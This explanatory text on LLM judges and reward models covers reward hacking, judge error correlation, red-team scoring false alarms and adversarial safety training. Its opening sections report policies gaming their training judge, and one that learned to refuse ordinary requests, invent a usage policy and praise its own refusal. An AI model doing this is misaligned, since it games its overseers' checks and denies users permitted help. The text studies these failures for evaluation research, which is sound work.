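*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading the judge used in training can be. Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The score given by Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score given by GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score given by Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

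Even if Claude is a stricter grader, a constant difference in strictness would shift the whole curve and couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. A bias that changed with the policy's style could do that, so the researchers also examined the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

Randomly leaving out 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the damage, since no shortcut earned a reward every time. On the science questions, the average score Claude gave late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. Leaving out criteria changes the training reward but doesn't remove the need for a separate evaluator.

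Scoring a policy with a different judge from the one it was trained against isn't always enough to catch reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to label training data for smaller judges, then trained policies against those judges with GRPO. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, policies earned the top score from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. When the smaller judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, so the policies appeared to have improved.

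The researchers then read more than 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented usage policy and add a favourable review of its own refusal. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, also overrated this policy's answers, preferring them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower on that benchmark, so the effect depended on the starting model.

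A panel of judges provides less independent evidence than its size suggests because the judges' errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies on the first RewardBench, close to the 0.40 between Gemini models. For six judges, the usual formula for correlated measurements gives $6/(1+5\times0.42)$, or about 1.9 independent judges. The paper estimates 1.88 on RewardBench and 1.96 on a set of safety preferences. Adding five open-weight judges raised these estimates to 3.83 and 3.11, though more independent evidence didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

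Offline DPO also needs a separate scorer for evaluation if a scorer labelled the preference pairs. The policy learns the labelling scorer's preferences even though that scorer takes no part in the training loop. People therefore need to read a sample of the answers whichever method produced the policy.

### Sorting red-team outputs

Running 1,000 red-team prompts on ten models produces 10,000 outputs. Most of these are usually harmless, so developers need a scorer to pick out the ones people should read.

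Even an accurate scorer can produce mostly false alarms when harmful outputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful and the scorer is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, it will flag about 95 harmful outputs and 495 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

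Only 95 of the 590 flags (16%) are correct. The scorer is still useful, because people can read 590 outputs much more easily than 10,000 and will find 95 of the 100 harmful ones. But counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%.

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct the estimate without reading every flag:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.059-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=0.01$$

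The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the developer believes this rate is 4% instead of 5%, the estimate doubles to about 2%.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the scorer flags any of the answers the attack produced. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and independent errors, ten harmless answers have a 40% chance of at least one flag, and 50 have a 92% chance. An attack can therefore appear stronger because it makes more attempts.

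*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that this happens in practice. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People agreed with only 1,437 of the flags, or 22%. (The paper reverses the percentages, but this doesn't fit its counts or its distribution of ratings.) When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of correct flags, an attack that relied on making many attempts went from strongest to weakest in one comparison.

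### How well different scorers agree with people

A second scorer could in theory remove most of the false alarms. If it were also 95% accurate and its errors were independent of the first scorer's, it would keep about 90 of the 95 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 16% to 78%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this kind of second check. Two safety classifiers, Aegis-Guard and LlamaGuard-3, and two models built to judge attacks, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier, labelled a balanced set of the flagged outputs. On average, they did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the cut-off wouldn't have helped much. For outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

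These results show that a second automatic check can fail on the outputs where it is most needed. On some requests, the four scorers agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. They may still be useful on ordinary text, because the test included only outputs that had already misled StrongREJECT or were truly harmful. It left out the easy refusals that make up most of a red-team run.

Reward models look far better on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where several scored above 96%. General-purpose judge models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored between 88 and 91%, though some providers' filters may have blocked requests to them. People had checked every example, but the task was only to prefer one suitable answer to three unsuitable ones for the same prompt, which doesn't require a cut-off that works across prompts. The answers also didn't come from the kinds of attack that caused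 the safety classifiers to make errors. The two studies therefore don't show which kind of scorer is best for red-teaming. A fair test would have reward models, judge models and safety classifiers score the same human-labelled outputs.

Red-team scoring needs one cut-off score for all prompts, so a reward model trained on outputs labelled safe or unsafe, like DeepSeek-R1's, suits it better than one trained only on preference pairs.

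Agreement among judge models is also limited. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between the verdicts of different safety judges and reports its results under several of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less reliable on subjective criteria and on subtle or regulated kinds of harm. It recommends measures of agreement that correct for chance. Without that correction, two judges that each flag a random 1% of outputs would show about 98% agreement.

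Overall accuracy can also hide differences between judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared how well eight judges could tell whether sources supported a research report. Some cheap judges did as well as expensive ones, but judges with similar overall scores had quite different false-alarm rates, and that rate matters most in the base-rate example. The test used a single document.

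### Adversarial training with pairwise judgements

In safety work, a judge model may be able to replace a trained reward model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* jointly trains an attacker model, which rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and a defender model, which answers them. A judge model compares two of the defender's answers and picks the better deflection if the original request was harmful, or the more helpful answer if it was harmless. The judge uses the opposite criteria for the attacker, so the attacker learns to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful.

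The judge's choices supply the pairs for an online DPO or IPO loss. The models generate text using a moving average of their recent weights, which makes training more stable. A GRPO version instead uses the judge's numerical score for each answer on its own.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns give the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful answer. GPT-4o, which was not the training judge, judged the answers. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

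| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| IPO, pairwise judge | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 64.4 | 91.6 |
| DPO, pairwise judge | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 | 94.4 |
| DPO, single-answer scores | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 | – |
| GRPO, single-answer scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 | 93.6 |

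IPO and DPO did about equally well with the pairwise judge. With single-answer scores, DPO fell to roughly GRPO's level, which suggests that much of GRPO's disadvantage came from the type of judgement rather than its loss. The moving average mattered even more, since without it DPO's rates of harmful answers rose to 19.9%, 49.5% and 25.0%.

The drop became visible only when GPT-4o graded both models. During training, the single-answer judge had appeared to give better results on validation, but each run used its own kind of judge for validation, so the scores weren't comparable.

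On Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO gave the fewest harmful answers, at 1.7%, 1.5% and 0.3% on the three safety tests. IPO's rates were 9.6%, 6.3% and 43.3%. But the GRPO model also refused many harmless requests, answering only 45.6% of them, compared with 78.8% for IPO. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7, while IPO's rose to 39.2. The researchers say that better settings or rewards might improve GRPO's results.

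The method works without a trained reward model because a pairwise judge's choices are enough to train on. But the judge picks the better of two answers even when both are harmful, so it can't replace an absolute scorer for counting failures. The evaluation still needed GPT-4o to decide whether each answer was harmful.

### Cost, consistency and drift

The cost of a judge depends mainly on how many answers it grades. Yang, Guo and colleagues list prices of \$0.15 per million input tokens and \$0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini, and \$3 and \$15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If each verdict takes 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, grading 10,000 red-team outputs would cost about \$3 with GPT-4o mini and \$60 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so there is little reason to train a reward model instead. Grading the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1's GRPO run would cost about \$1,400 or \$32,000.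 Pairwise judging adds to this. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' GRPO experiments, it took about six times as long as scoring answers one at a time.

Access to a judge model can matter more than its price. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful requests to commercial models for judgement often led to account suspensions. A reward model, classifier or open-weight judge that runs on a developer's own machines avoids this problem.

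It also avoids unannounced changes. Suppose a provider updates its judge and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%. In the base-rate example, flags would rise from 590 to 788, and the tested model would seem a third more dangerous although it had not changed. Liu, Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 as a benchmark judge partly because its clearer versioning made results more reproducible. Providers can also retire a fixed version. A developer who changes judges can score a stored set of human-labelled outputs with both judges, and regrade earlier models with the new one before comparing them with later models.

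Freezing a scorer keeps its scores comparable over time, but not necessarily accurate. New policies write differently and new attacks produce unfamiliar text, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy varied with both the policy and the attack. Frozen reward models and judges therefore need fresh human labels from time to time, especially for outputs near the cut-off and for a random sample of those the scorer didn't flag.
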